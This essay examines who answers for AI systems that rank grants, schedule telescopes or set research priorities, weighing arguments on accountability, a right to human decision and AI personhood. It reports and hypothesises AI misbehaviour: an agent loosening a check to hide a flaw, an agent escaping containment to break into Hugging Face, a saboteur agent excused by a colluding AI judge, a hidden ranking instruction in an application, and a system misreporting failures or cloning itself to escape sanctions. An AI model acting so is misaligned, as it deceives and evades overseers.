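DeBardeleben, the Los Alamos researcher, argues more carefully and draws a less sweeping conclusion in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (August 2026). The argument starts from how institutions give people authority. Suppose a scientist is running a physics simulation, and a built-in check shows that the result breaks a conservation law. She could loosen the check, and the run would look like a success. Her laboratory might never find out, but if it did, she could lose her standing or her job. She knows this before she decides,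 which gives her a reason to leave the check alone even if she is not especially honest.

An AI agent in charge of the same run has no job or standing to lose. If it loosens the check and somebody notices, engineers can retrain it, take away some of its tools or shut it down. These steps change what happens next time, but the prospect of them did not restrain the agent when it acted. DeBardeleben uses the term *accountability asymmetry* for this difference between a human delegate, whose own future depends on how they use their authority, and an AI system, whose errors have consequences only for the people and institutions around it.

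DeBardeleben's main point is that neither alignment nor liability, the remedies people often propose, can substitute for accountability. *Alignment* means training a system to behave as people intend. In a funding agency, it might mean teaching the ranking system to prefer sound proposals to fashionable ones. Accountability applies to a person, such as a programme officer who knows that her director will review her decisions. Liability applies to the organisation, which may have to pay if its system discriminates against some applicants. A system can therefore be well aligned without being accountable, and its owner can be liable even though the system had nothing at stake.

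Better foresight does not close the gap either. A simulation agent may correctly predict that a looser numerical tolerance will hide a flaw in the model, and loosen it anyway because its reward depends on finishing the run. DeBardeleben adds that if the objective is wrong, an agent that predicts well may find neater shortcuts. A ranking system trained to maximise papers per pound could likewise predict that its rejections will end a slow but important line of research, and still reject every project in it.

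DeBardeleben's chief example comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing an agent on hacking exercises when the agent escaped from the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed each step. Some accounts said the model "went rogue". DeBardeleben thinks this description puts accountability in the wrong place, because the agent was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

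The argument does not assume that people are reliable or that AI systems lack consciousness. DeBardeleben expects many systems to outperform many people, and accepts that future ones might come to care about continuing to exist. But giving them such stakes could also teach them to hide their mistakes.

Andy Masley disputes this view in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*. He argues that punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and an unreliable one, since many people are punished and go on behaving badly. Engineers can watch everything a computer does, rewrite it at the first sign of trouble and replace every copy at once, which would be a monstrous way to treat an employee. Masley estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo's driverless cars over the same distance, and many of those drivers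 speed away before anyone can identify them.

Masley is probably right about some decisions. Firing a careless official prevents only that official's future mistakes, while correcting a ranking system can prevent the same mistake in every later ranking. But somebody has to notice the error first. People can see a dead cat, but they can't see what researchers would have discovered with a grant that was rejected, so engineers may never learn that the system needs fixing.

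The same difficulty weakens DeBardeleben's side of the comparison. A programme officer who turned down a brilliant idea ten years ago has probably never heard about it, and so has little reason to fear the consequences of turning down another. Fear of consequences works better against misconduct that a colleague could discover, such as favouring a friend or scoring proposals without reading them. Accountability in research funding therefore encourages honesty and diligence but does little to help officials pick the right projects. It may even make them timid, since funding a conspicuous failure is more likely to hurt them than missing a success no one knows about.

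### A named owner for every rule

DeBardeleben's October paper, which contains the example of the 10,000 candidate materials, applies the asymmetry to science by dividing selection into two stages. Agents first spend computing time on searches and simulations, where a mistake does comparatively little harm. Then a few of their proposals get access to a facility, which uses up beam time or rare material that is hard to recover. DeBardeleben therefore wants each request for an experiment to state which uncertainty the measurement would reduce and how either result would change the programme.

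The institution should name an owner for every ranking rule and every consequential action, and record how each rule changes when priorities conflict or new evidence arrives. Agents may prepare and challenge a risk assessment, but an authorised person or body must decide whether to accept the remaining risk and proceed. In DeBardeleben's view, agents cannot gain this authority by reasoning more, just as they cannot produce a missing measurement by reasoning.

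For the telescope night, it seems enough for the scheduling rule to have an owner. The astronomer can ask that person why the rule favours short observations over long ones, and the observatory can change the rule. Some observations cannot be made later, such as those of an exploding star that fades within weeks, so the observatory might treat requests for them as consequential actions with their own owner.

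The grant is harder to classify. If the agency rejects 3,000 applications a year under one rule, the rule's owner can defend the rule and its expected error rate but may know nothing about the biologist's proposal. The biologist could complain to the owner, even though nobody had decided about her work. DeBardeleben's requirement is weaker here than the demand that a person answer for every decision, unless the agency counts each rejection as consequential.

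Closing the disease programme is clearly a consequential decision. Its owner should be the minister or a senior official with the power to keep the programme open. It should not be the engineer who maintains the ranking software, because the engineer can explain the score but could not have refused to act on it.

DeBardeleben lets the owner be a person or a body, which fits awkwardly with the argument from asymmetry. A committee has no career, so the pressure DeBardeleben describes can act only on its members, and it may be slight if nobody knows how each of them voted. The reasons for wanting an owner are therefore reasons for wanting at least one identifiable person.

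### When the organisation pays

One objection is that the law already solves this problem. Regulators and courts hold the organisations that designed or used an autopilot or a medical device to account, not the device itself, and those organisations have strong reason to be careful. On this view, a funder that uses an AI system is responsible for what the system does, and looking for a responsible person as well adds nothing.

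DeBardeleben accepts much of this and says his argument depends on it, since he does not want to shift blame from the organisation to the model. He objects that liability settles who pays after a failure, but the organisation still needs a way to stop a bad action beforehand. Many failures begin with a shortcut that looks reasonable at the time, as when an agent repeats an analysis until the results look clean. A fine two years later does not show what should have stopped the agent. The organisation therefore has to assign its general duty to particular people with the authority to intervene.

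Research adds a difficulty that DeBardeleben does not discuss. A liable organisation pays for harm that somebody can prove, but the usual harm from a bad allocation decision is that a discovery is never made. The owner of a camera damaged by the observatory's system can send a bill, but if the ministry closes the one programme that would have found a treatment, the patients will probably never know, and they could hardly sue if they did. Liability therefore gives organisations almost no reason to take care over most decisions of this kind, so it can't be enough.

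The better case for a named owner in research may therefore rest less on deterrence than DeBardeleben suggests. Someone who can be questioned about a ranking rule will hear from applicants and patients who think it is wrong, and can change it. That is useful even when no one can prove the rule did harm, and even when the owner has nothing to fear.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka argues that something can still be missing even when the AI system was right and nobody needs to answer for a mistake. She distinguishes this from the familiar *responsibility gap*, in which an outcome calls for someone to be responsible but no one meets the conditions. In her cases, it is already clear who has the responsibility, such as a patient's doctor or a defendant's judge, and the wrong is that they fail to take up a duty that belongs to them.

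Susienka borrows the idea of *recognition respect* from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who described it in 1977 as the respect people are due simply because they are human moral agents. When a court sends somebody to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, Susienka holds that the person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will do to their life. She calls this *bearing the moral weight*. A decision-maker, such as a doctor, may consult an AI system, but must then endorse its recommendation for this person, knowing what it means for them, rather than merely read it out.

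Susienka argues that a machine cannot fill the role because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Even if a machine could, she would doubt that people may hand it duties that arise from their own relationships.

AI systems judge people by what usually happens to others like them, and Susienka objects that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case." That goes too far, since a patient who learns that 90 per cent of people with her condition recover has learned something useful about her own prospects, and human doctors consult the same figures. Susienka's more defensible point is that a doctor who has the figures must still decide what to do for the patient.

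Susienka also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Judges who have to impose a harsh sentence on one defendant after another repeatedly see how harsh it is, and some may begin to argue against it. An automated court could impose the same sentence correctly for decades without anyone having that experience.

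This part applies fairly well to research. An official who has to tell a patients' group that their disease came last may start to wonder whether the ministry should count patients without considering how badly each one suffers. When a system applies the criterion perfectly, nobody has to have the conversation that might prompt that doubt.

### The right to a human decision

Several philosophers and governments have tried to turn concerns like Susienka's into a right. Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that people rightly care about how an institution reaches a decision as well as about the result. For a cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and most patients would not mind whether a doctor or a machine made the diagnosis. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge loses a form of reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if the robot is less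 biased and more consistent than a human judge. The machine does not share in human solidarity, and people cannot hold it accountable as they could a human judge.

Tasioulas has another argument that fits research more closely. When values conflict, there may be several reasonable options and no single best one. People express and develop their characters by choosing among such options, which gives them a reason to make the choice themselves. Many funding decisions look like this once reviewers have removed the weak proposals. Tasioulas admits that public bodies also have to treat like cases alike, and that there may not be one correct balance between this consistency and self-expression.

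According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas's later project uses the phrase "right to a human decision", which does not appear in the essay. The *Community Perspective* presents this right as an example of a new human right for the age of AI.

The idea is older in law. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right not to face a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a computer-generated risk score could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the United States and several other governments have endorsed some version of the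 right, usually one that lets a human review important automated decisions and have the final word.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against such a right, although Susienka lists him as an advocate. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for the right and finds that none justifies it in general. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that people have tested and can challenge in court.

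People choose an algorithm's training data, goals and design, so every machine decision already involves human decisions. For Huq, a right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person steps in after the machine has judged a particular case, and he sees no good reason why the timing should matter so much.

Huq holds that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, similarly complains that lawmakers in Europe and the United States, in recent legislation, insist on a human most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite considerable evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport.

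Dignity does not clearly favour human decision-makers either. It can be humiliating to appear before an official who ranks you in a few minutes and may dislike you, and Huq suggests that an impersonal machine might spare people this. Human institutions also sometimes decide without giving reasons, as the United States Supreme Court does when it refuses most appeals.

The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance and did not get it because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that the remedy is to audit and repair the system, because reviewing individual cases takes time away from that work and human reviewers may introduce more errors than they remove. This is a reasonable way to reduce the total number of mistakes,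 but it offers little to people who are wrongly flagged before the audit is done.

Huq and Susienka disagree mainly about what human decisions are like in practice. Susienka describes a judge who takes the defendant seriously, while Huq describes an overworked official. A right to a human decision would guarantee only that a human decides, and an official who spends two minutes on a file shows very little recognition respect. If most officials work like that, the right would secure little of what Susienka values in a human decision.

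### Judges, doctors and funders

In Susienka's central cases, the decision-maker has duties to a particular person, and the decision affects something as important as that person's liberty or health. Research decisions seldom have both features.

By inviting the biologist's application, the agency took on a duty to her to read it fairly. But it is judging a proposal, and its main duty is to the public that pays for the research. A doctor is supposed to put the patient first, whereas a programme officer who put the applicant first would be doing the job badly. The biologist may still lose years of work because of the refusal, and her staff may lose their jobs. Tasioulas asks whether ranking job applicants' résumés automatically is disrespectful even if the ranking is fair, and grant applicants could ask the same. They have a good claim to reasons and to somebody who will hear an appeal, but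 it is less obvious that they have a claim to someone who feels how serious the refusal is.

Susienka's argument has almost no force in the astronomer's case. If the observatory drew lots among equally good proposals, nobody could reasonably feel degraded by losing, but it would be outrageous for a judge to decide a prison sentence that way. This contrast suggests that her argument covers fewer kinds of decisions than "high-stakes" might imply. She expects the protected decisions to be those about people's liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the exact boundary to public debate.

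The disease programme has the highest stakes of the three but lacks the relationship, since the minister is not the patients' doctor and has probably never met any of them. The ministry also could not judge each patient individually, because choosing between diseases means treating people as numbers, whoever makes the choice. Huq observes that American law gives people no individual hearing before a legislature passes a general rule, even one that changes their lives dramatically. Closing a programme is more like such a rule than like a court's sentence. Some of the people it harms may not have the disease yet, so no official could face them.

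But Susienka also includes the duties citizens have to one another, and these do apply. A minister can meet the patients' association, admit what its members will lose by the decision, and defend it as her own. A patient might reasonably want that even if the minister reached the same answer as the machine.

Huq's position also gives some support to this view. He confines machine decisions to those that officials make in large numbers and that have enough past data for good predictions. Ranking grants might qualify at an agency with decades of applications. Closing a disease programme is rare, however, and depends on how much weight to give a small number of severely ill people. Huq accepts that people may fairly object when an algorithm settles a question of values, because the method does not suit the question. But he was writing about predictive tools, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right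 to a Better Decision* points out that the technology has changed dramatically since 2020. Today's systems can argue about values at length, so defenders of the limit can no longer justify it by what machines are unable to do.

### Panels without names

Applicants for research money often never learn who judged them. Reviewers stay anonymous, a panel combines their scores, and the refusal arrives in a standard letter. Each participant can think that the others made the decision. Bonderud quotes one person as saying, about AI in companies, that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability." If science has worked this way for decades, it seems unfair to demand a named person only when a machine does the judging.

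Susienka writes that recognition also fails when the weight is so diffuse that nobody acknowledges carrying it, as happens on some review panels. She would therefore have to say that the biologist may have suffered the same wrong under the old system, though perhaps to a lesser degree because several people at least read her proposal. This position is consistent, but it makes the argument a criticism of impersonal institutions in general, with AI as a severe case.

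The institutional argument gives a better reason to distinguish a human panel from an AI system. Applicants do not know who the reviewers are, but the agency does, and it can stop inviting a reviewer who is careless or who blocks a rival's proposal. The programme officer is named and reports to a manager. These pressures are weak, as DeBardeleben says accountability often is, but they act on the people who make the judgments. When an AI system replaces the panel, nobody at that stage is subject to them, and the agency has to decide who will be instead.

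The agency could ask an officer to read and sign every refusal. At half an hour each, 3,000 refusals would take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. That is expensive but not unreasonable for an agency that distributes hundreds of millions of pounds. Individual review would be pointless for the 9,960 materials that agents reject in a single run, because materials are not owed recognition respect and the next run may reject as many again. In that case, the only person who can sensibly answer is the owner of the rule, who can answer for the rule but not for each rejection.

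## The view that an AI system could itself be held responsible

The AI system has read every proposal, including the many rejected ones that the owner of the ranking rule has never looked at. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have therefore asked whether people could hold the system itself responsible. They rarely claim that a system in use today qualifies. Some argue that being a machine does not in itself rule out responsibility, and others that communities may find it useful to treat certain AI systems as responsible, whatever those systems are like inside.

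### Four conditions and one ranking system

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone morally responsible, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts share three conditions: the person had some control over what happened, could have known the possible consequences, and acted freely. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, also requires control and knowledge, and adds that a responsible agent must be able to judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgment. A further condition is that it makes sense to praise or punish the agent, which *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* holds is true only of conscious beings, who can feel pride or shame.

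Suppose the funding agency's AI system that rejected the biologist's application is an agent built on a large language model. It reads 3,000 applications, checks them against the published literature, writes a paragraph on each and ranks them. The agency funds the top 300, and the biologist's application ranks 412th.

The agent had control in the ordinary sense, since its ranking determined who got the money, and she would have placed higher if it had given more weight to her pilot data. A critic could say that it was never free, because its developers and the agency set its goals. List answers a similar objection by pointing out that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is imperfect, because parents cannot quickly rewrite a child's goals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that philosophers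 have not agreed on which capacities make humans free.

The agent probably meets the knowledge condition too. It has read more than any reviewer and can predict what a refusal might do to a small laboratory. If this biologist doesn't mention in her application that she will have to lay off two people, the agent won't know, but neither would a human reviewer with the same file.

Responsiveness to moral reasons is much harder to check. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, wrote that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That was a fair description of most scoring software at the time. Today an official can tell a ranking agent in plain English that its criteria neglect rare but terrible diseases, and the agent can work out which applications this affects and move them up. It is difficult to tell from outside whether the agent has responded to a reason or obeyed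 an instruction. One test is whether it also resists bad reasons. If an applicant hides an instruction in the file to rank the application first, and the agent complies, it was not weighing reasons.

DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the agent because it shared the agent's objection. This looks more like acting on a moral view than carrying out an instruction, though that does not make the behavior desirable.

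The ranking agent does not meet the fourth condition. As far as anyone knows, it cannot feel shame, and it has no salary or reputation to lose. List omits this condition and assumes that the other three are enough. Much of the disagreement about machine responsibility is therefore about whether the fourth is also necessary.

### Good and evil without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) separated the question of whether something can do good or evil from the question of whether it is responsible for doing so, which people usually ask together. They argued that some software can do good or evil, and their argument did not require it to have free will or mental states.

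On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings by changing its state, can change state without any outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does either. It is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. To judge it, people choose something they can observe and set a threshold for it. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

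The funding agency might require, for example, that applicants from small universities succeed at least 90 per cent as often as equally strong applicants from large ones. A ranking agent that managed only 80 per cent in one round would be evil in this technical sense, regardless of intent. The threshold is closer to a quality standard than to what most people mean by good and evil. Floridi and Sanders would call the agent accountable, as the source of the harm, but not responsible. This lets people identify a system as the source of an unfair result before they have found a person to blame. Their sense of "accountable" is much weaker than Bovens's, because the system does not have to explain itself to anybody or face consequences.

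Floridi and Sanders also hold that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level at which people describe it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply, uses this claim to argue against them. A user may see software that seems to make its own decisions, while its designer sees a fixed table of instructions. In that case, according to the reply, the software is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

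Language models are hard to place in this scheme. Developers usually fix a model's numerical parameters before releasing it, so the model resembles the unchanging table. But an agent built on it may keep notes from earlier funding rounds and reread them before the next one. Those notes, which no designer wrote, can change how the agent ranks proposals.

Véliz makes the more basic objection that a being that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent. Her example is what philosophers of mind call a "zombie", an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but feels nothing. She argues that a zombie could not understand what is wrong with hurting someone, because that requires knowing what pain is like. A robot may offer to carry a man's shopping, but his aching arms cannot be its reason for offering, since it has no experience of aching. For a system that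 feels nothing, she writes, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one weighs. A ranking program would represent Weinberg's criteria in much the same way.

This argument applies better to some research decisions than to others. Someone weighing a rare, agonising disease against a common, mild one arguably needs to know what agony is. It is harder to see why that knowledge would matter in deciding which of two alloys to put in the furnace first. People also blame someone who injures others even if, because of a rare condition, that person has never felt physical pain. Véliz could answer that such people have known other kinds of distress, so the example doesn't refute her. But it suggests that a moral agent can understand some harms without having felt them.

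Véliz thinks it matters whether AI systems are moral agents, because if they are not, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do, and if they are, people should presumably be ready to sue them, imprison them and respect their rights. Floridi and Sanders avoid this choice by separating moral agency from responsibility, but their ranking agent could then be evil without anyone having to answer for it.

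### If a company can be responsible

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. Many philosophers conclude from such cases that the company itself was responsible, over and above the people who worked there. List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that anyone who accepts this should be prepared to accept that AI systems could be responsible too.

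List first argues that some organisations really are agents. Economists cannot explain what a firm does without treating it as something with beliefs and goals, and he takes this as provisional evidence that it has them. But being an agent is not enough for moral responsibility, since animals are agents and nobody holds them morally responsible. Wanting something to blame is not enough either. A hurricane is not morally responsible for the damage it does, even when no one else is at fault.

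A well-organised company can also judge its own conduct. It has an ethics committee and a compliance department, and it can change what it does when they object. Outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls being "conversable". List sees no reason why only an organisation made of people could do this. He suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips. In his view, an electronic system that could judge and answer in the same way would be equally fit to bear responsibility, though in 2021 he did not claim that any such system existed.

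An AI agent that ranks applications can now explain a refusal and revise it when the applicant points out a mistake. It is harder to know whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the ranking. Companies also give false reasons, but investigators can read their minutes and question their staff.

Some lawyers compare AI systems to corporations more bluntly. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote Gabriel Hallevy, who argues that criminal law already treats corporations as having life, freedom and property, and that it would be unreasonable not to treat AI systems the same way because they imitate human attributes much better than corporations do. They also quote Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who say that corporations take examples of corporate punishment very seriously. The comparison is weakest on this point, because corporations respond to punishment through directors who worry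 about their bonuses, while an AI system contains nobody who could worry.

List considers a related objection, that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. He replies that it does not matter how an organisation responds, so software might do it by some other mechanism. This is a reasonable answer about reasoning, but it does not explain how software could fear punishment. If a ranking agent's insurance pays a fine, the victims get their money, but only the people who buy the insurance have a reason to be more careful.

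List proposes that regulators license autonomous AI for high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or human legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Systems might carry a recorder like the one in an aircraft, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. Where a system could not be made responsible, its owners might have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability could plausibly fill gaps in responsibility only by relying on independently justified claims about group responsibility. A research funder that applied for List's licence today would almost certainly have to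 name human representatives, much as DeBardeleben wants funders to name an owner.

Group responsibility may be more useful when applied to the funder than to its software. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* gives the example of the British state and its National Health Service, which on this view are culpable for knowingly giving patients contaminated blood products and then covering it up. If a funding agency is a group agent, its AI ranking system can be one of its parts, like its panels and payroll office. The biologist can then blame the agency for an unfair refusal without deciding whether the software could deserve blame. The agency also has a budget, a reputation and a duty to the public, all of which the software lacks.

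### Ships, a river and a dead donor

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community assigns to solve a problem, and they decline to ask what AI systems really are. The bundle includes obligations the person owes to others (responsibilities) and obligations others owe to the person (rights). Communities can assign some of these without the rest, as they already do with property when they let someone use land but not sell it. An AI system could therefore be open to sanctions without having a vote, or sign contracts without anyone believing it is conscious.

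Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from the law of the sea. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so courts allow people to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can seize the vessel or its cargo and sell it to pay the claim. A ship's legal personhood therefore concerns what it owes to people. New Zealand's Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017. The local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor, and its personhood is mostly about people's obligations to it. Leibo and colleagues think that some AI systems might need the ship's kind of personhood and others the river's.

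They worry most about software without an owner. An AI agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers, keep running after its owner died, and cause harm years later. They consider requiring every system to have a human owner or guardian, but expect this to fail too often, because owners die or hide, and those who can be found may argue that they could not have foreseen what the system did.

Research funding rarely has this problem, because a national funding agency cannot leave the country and will still exist next year. Leibo and colleagues mention that the Albanian government said in 2025 that it had appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, as part of a campaign against corruption. Awarding public contracts is similar to awarding grants. If the AI minister awards contracts badly, Albanians know which government appointed it, and dismissing it would not harm the software.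 Treating the AI as a person would add little, and might help the government disown the AI's decisions.

The argument does apply to one kind of funder. Leibo and colleagues imagine a "generative ghost", an AI system trained on a dead person's diaries and messages, that might be given tasks such as running a charitable foundation in the spirit of that person's values. Suppose the foundation pays for medical research, and the donor left no trustees. Patients who found its priorities absurd would have nobody to complain to. It would be a real improvement if a court could freeze the ghost's account, as it would arrest a ship. But a court could also appoint human trustees, and then the ghost would not need to be a person of any kind.

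An arrested ship cannot explain why it hit the pier, so it is not accountable by Bovens's definition. An AI system could at least be asked for an explanation. Yet the pragmatic argument would apply equally well to a system that never answered, since it mainly requires somewhere to send the lawsuit and assets to seize. The argument also doesn't specify who must find the arrangement useful, and developers might welcome a rule that moved liability from them to their software. Leibo and colleagues guard against this only by assuming that the companies behind the underlying models are already accountable.

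### Why journals refuse AI authors

Many journals will not list an AI system as an author because they hold that it cannot be accountable for the work. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review published online by *Frontiers in Genetics* in September, Pennock (2026) argues that this also applies to systems that can do research independently, since nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock also rejects calling such a system a "scientist" and argues that the people who use it have to supervise it closely, disclose what it did, and answer questions about the work from other scientists and the public.

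If Véliz is right, an AI system cannot be responsible because it feels nothing, and no new policy could change that. Heidari and Mohseni also think AI systems cannot be held responsible, but because of present arrangements. AI systems don't answer to professional norms, nobody can sanction them as a scientific community sanctions its members, and they stake no reputation on what they claim. But Heidari and Mohseni concede that communities decide who counts as a member and who has the standing to be held responsible, and have revised both decisions in the past. They accept that an AI system that could one day answer for its claims as scientists do would have a strong case for both membership and standing.

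Journals' treatment of human authors suggests that the rule rests mostly on present facts. Journals publish papers by physics collaborations with thousands of members, hardly any of whom could defend every part of the analysis, and papers whose authors died before publication. Editors need someone to contact when a figure looks wrong, and some way to correct the record or report misconduct, but they don't check whether each author can feel shame. An AI system with a permanent address and something to lose might one day meet these needs. A journal that still wanted to exclude it would need Véliz's argument or a similar one, and would have to defend a view about consciousness that its present rule does not mention.

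Authorship would still be easier to grant an AI system than responsibility for a research priority. Other laboratories can repeat an experiment and catch the author's mistake, but funding agencies don't rerun a round with different winners. Being responsible for a choice also doesn't give anyone the right to make it. Who has that right is a separate question, which Heidari and Mohseni leave to the wider community.

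### Making a ranking system punishable

To hold its AI system responsible for having put the rare disease last, the health ministry would need the same system to still exist when the consequences appeared. The system would also need something to lose, and a forum would need the power to take that away.

An AI system would need a lasting identity to be held responsible for a research priority, because it may take ten years to find out that the priority was wrong, and by then the ministry will have replaced the underlying model many times. DeBardeleben points out that a single call to a language model often leaves no memory behind, and that any continuity usually comes from the software around it. Leibo and colleagues therefore identify the agent with its history, data, tools and connecting code, not with the model. A registrar could certify this package, which might keep its identity when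 the model is replaced, much as a ministry does when its staff change.

But software is easy to copy. An agent under sanction could clone itself and obtain new credentials, like a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. Leibo and colleagues suggest non-transferable identities, permanent records of which agent created which, and probation for new agents from an operator with a bad history. In a ministry, evasion is more likely to come from officials, who could respond to a scandal by installing a new version of the system and blaming the old one.

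Leibo and colleagues propose requiring an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it may do. Their proposal is a digital equivalent of the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that an owner could give a slave to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues also cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that sanctions could deter AI systems with property rights, because those systems would have something to lose.

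Owning money is not enough to make an AI system punishable by a fine. If a ministry puts £5 million in an account for its ranking system and a court takes the money, the ministry loses £5 million. The system loses something only if it prefers having the money, and developers would have to train it to have that preference.

The easiest part of holding an AI system responsible is arranging a forum to question it. A board of scientists and patients could ask the system about its ranking, and it would probably answer patiently. In one arrangement that Leibo and colleagues describe, other AI agents would help supervise the system and would share the penalty if it did harm. In Anthropic's experiments, an AI judge excused a saboteur, which suggests that this arrangement would need careful testing.

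Leibo and colleagues give sanctions four purposes: to deter, to satisfy people's wish for justice, to take a faulty system out of use, and to reform it. Engineers already do the last two, which are possible even with a system that cares about nothing. Satisfying the wish for justice depends on the people harmed, and it seems unlikely that the 900 patients would feel much better on hearing that a program had lost its registration. The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that anyone can punish a machine. Deterrence is the purpose that requires the system to have a stake of its own, and DeBardeleben calls the lack of such a stake accountability asymmetry.

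Penalties might influence a future system that cared about its reputation or about continuing to run, but DeBardeleben warns against deliberately creating such concerns. A system that wanted to keep its authority might resist being shut down or hide its defects, so an institution trying to deter misconduct could end up teaching the system to evade oversight. For deterrence to work, the institution would have to impose sanctions reliably without giving the system new reasons to escape them, which he calls a demanding condition.

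An AI system that ranks research would have unusually good opportunities to avoid being penalized. Suppose developers train it to value its registration, and the board suspends it whenever too many of the projects it funded fail. It could protect itself by funding only safe projects, as nervous officials do. If it also writes the progress reports that the board reads, it could describe a failed project as an informative negative result. It could reject proposals that might show its earlier rankings were wrong, and the board would have trouble noticing.

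Human officials have the same temptations, and institutions still prefer them to have careers. But an official's colleagues may notice what she is hiding, and institutions have had centuries to learn how people cover up mistakes. A single AI system could write most of the records used to assess it. DeBardeleben's warning is a prediction, not a finding about ranking systems, but the incentive it describes is easy to create by accident.

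A more cautious ministry could keep the registration, the deposit and the board without making the system care about them. The deposit would compensate people who could prove a loss, and engineers would correct any faults the board found. The system would have an address and a record, but no reason to hide anything from the board. It would also have no reason of its own to take care, so the ministry would still need an official to read the board's findings, with the power to switch the system off.

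## The view that delegating the choice can be acceptable

A funder could agree that nobody can hold an AI system responsible and still let one choose which research to fund. Organisations already rely on thermometers and lotteries, which cannot be held responsible, and hold people accountable for how they use them. Those who find delegation acceptable think AI could be used similarly in research. They give several arguments, some of which support much less delegation than others.

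A few scientists expect AI to run research by itself. Ross King built Adam, a laboratory robot that in 2009 proposed and confirmed new facts about yeast. In Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), he says that AI will eventually generate research questions and set the direction of research. Speaking in April 2026, he did not think this was close, because AI systems produced good ideas within narrow areas but lacked the big picture. Six months later OpenAI's model produced its 372 families of mathematical results, though OpenAI had supplied the problems.

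Hector Zenil, who led a review of the field, predicts systems that will "actively do science without a scientist in the loop", according to King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026). He thinks people may have to choose between limiting discovery to what humans can understand and letting machines make discoveries that nobody can fully understand. But his review calls collaboration the most realistic and desired outcome, with people guiding the goals and judging which results matter.

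### The cost of waiting

King wants faster science because he thinks it may be the only way to deal with disease and hunger. Whether AI also picks better projects than people do is an empirical question, but if it does, waiting for a person to make each decision may delay a cure.

Suppose a search for a drug takes forty rounds of experiments, and the result of each round determines the next. An automated laboratory finishes a round in a week. If a committee takes two weeks to approve each round, the search takes 120 weeks instead of 40. If the disease kills 10,000 people a year and the drug would have saved all of them, the 80-week delay results in about 15,000 more deaths.

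But people can own the search without approving every round. They could agree at the start on a budget, a rule for choosing experiments and the conditions under which the system must stop. That would delay the work by two weeks instead of eighty. So delay is a strong argument against requiring a signature for each decision, but hardly an argument against naming an owner for the rule.

A defender of delegation can reply that nobody can write a precise rule for a search with unpredictable results. The rule would have to be something like "run whichever experiment is most likely to help", which leaves nearly every real choice to the system. This reply is fair, but it shifts the discussion from delay to how far a person who owns a vague rule also owns the choices made under it.

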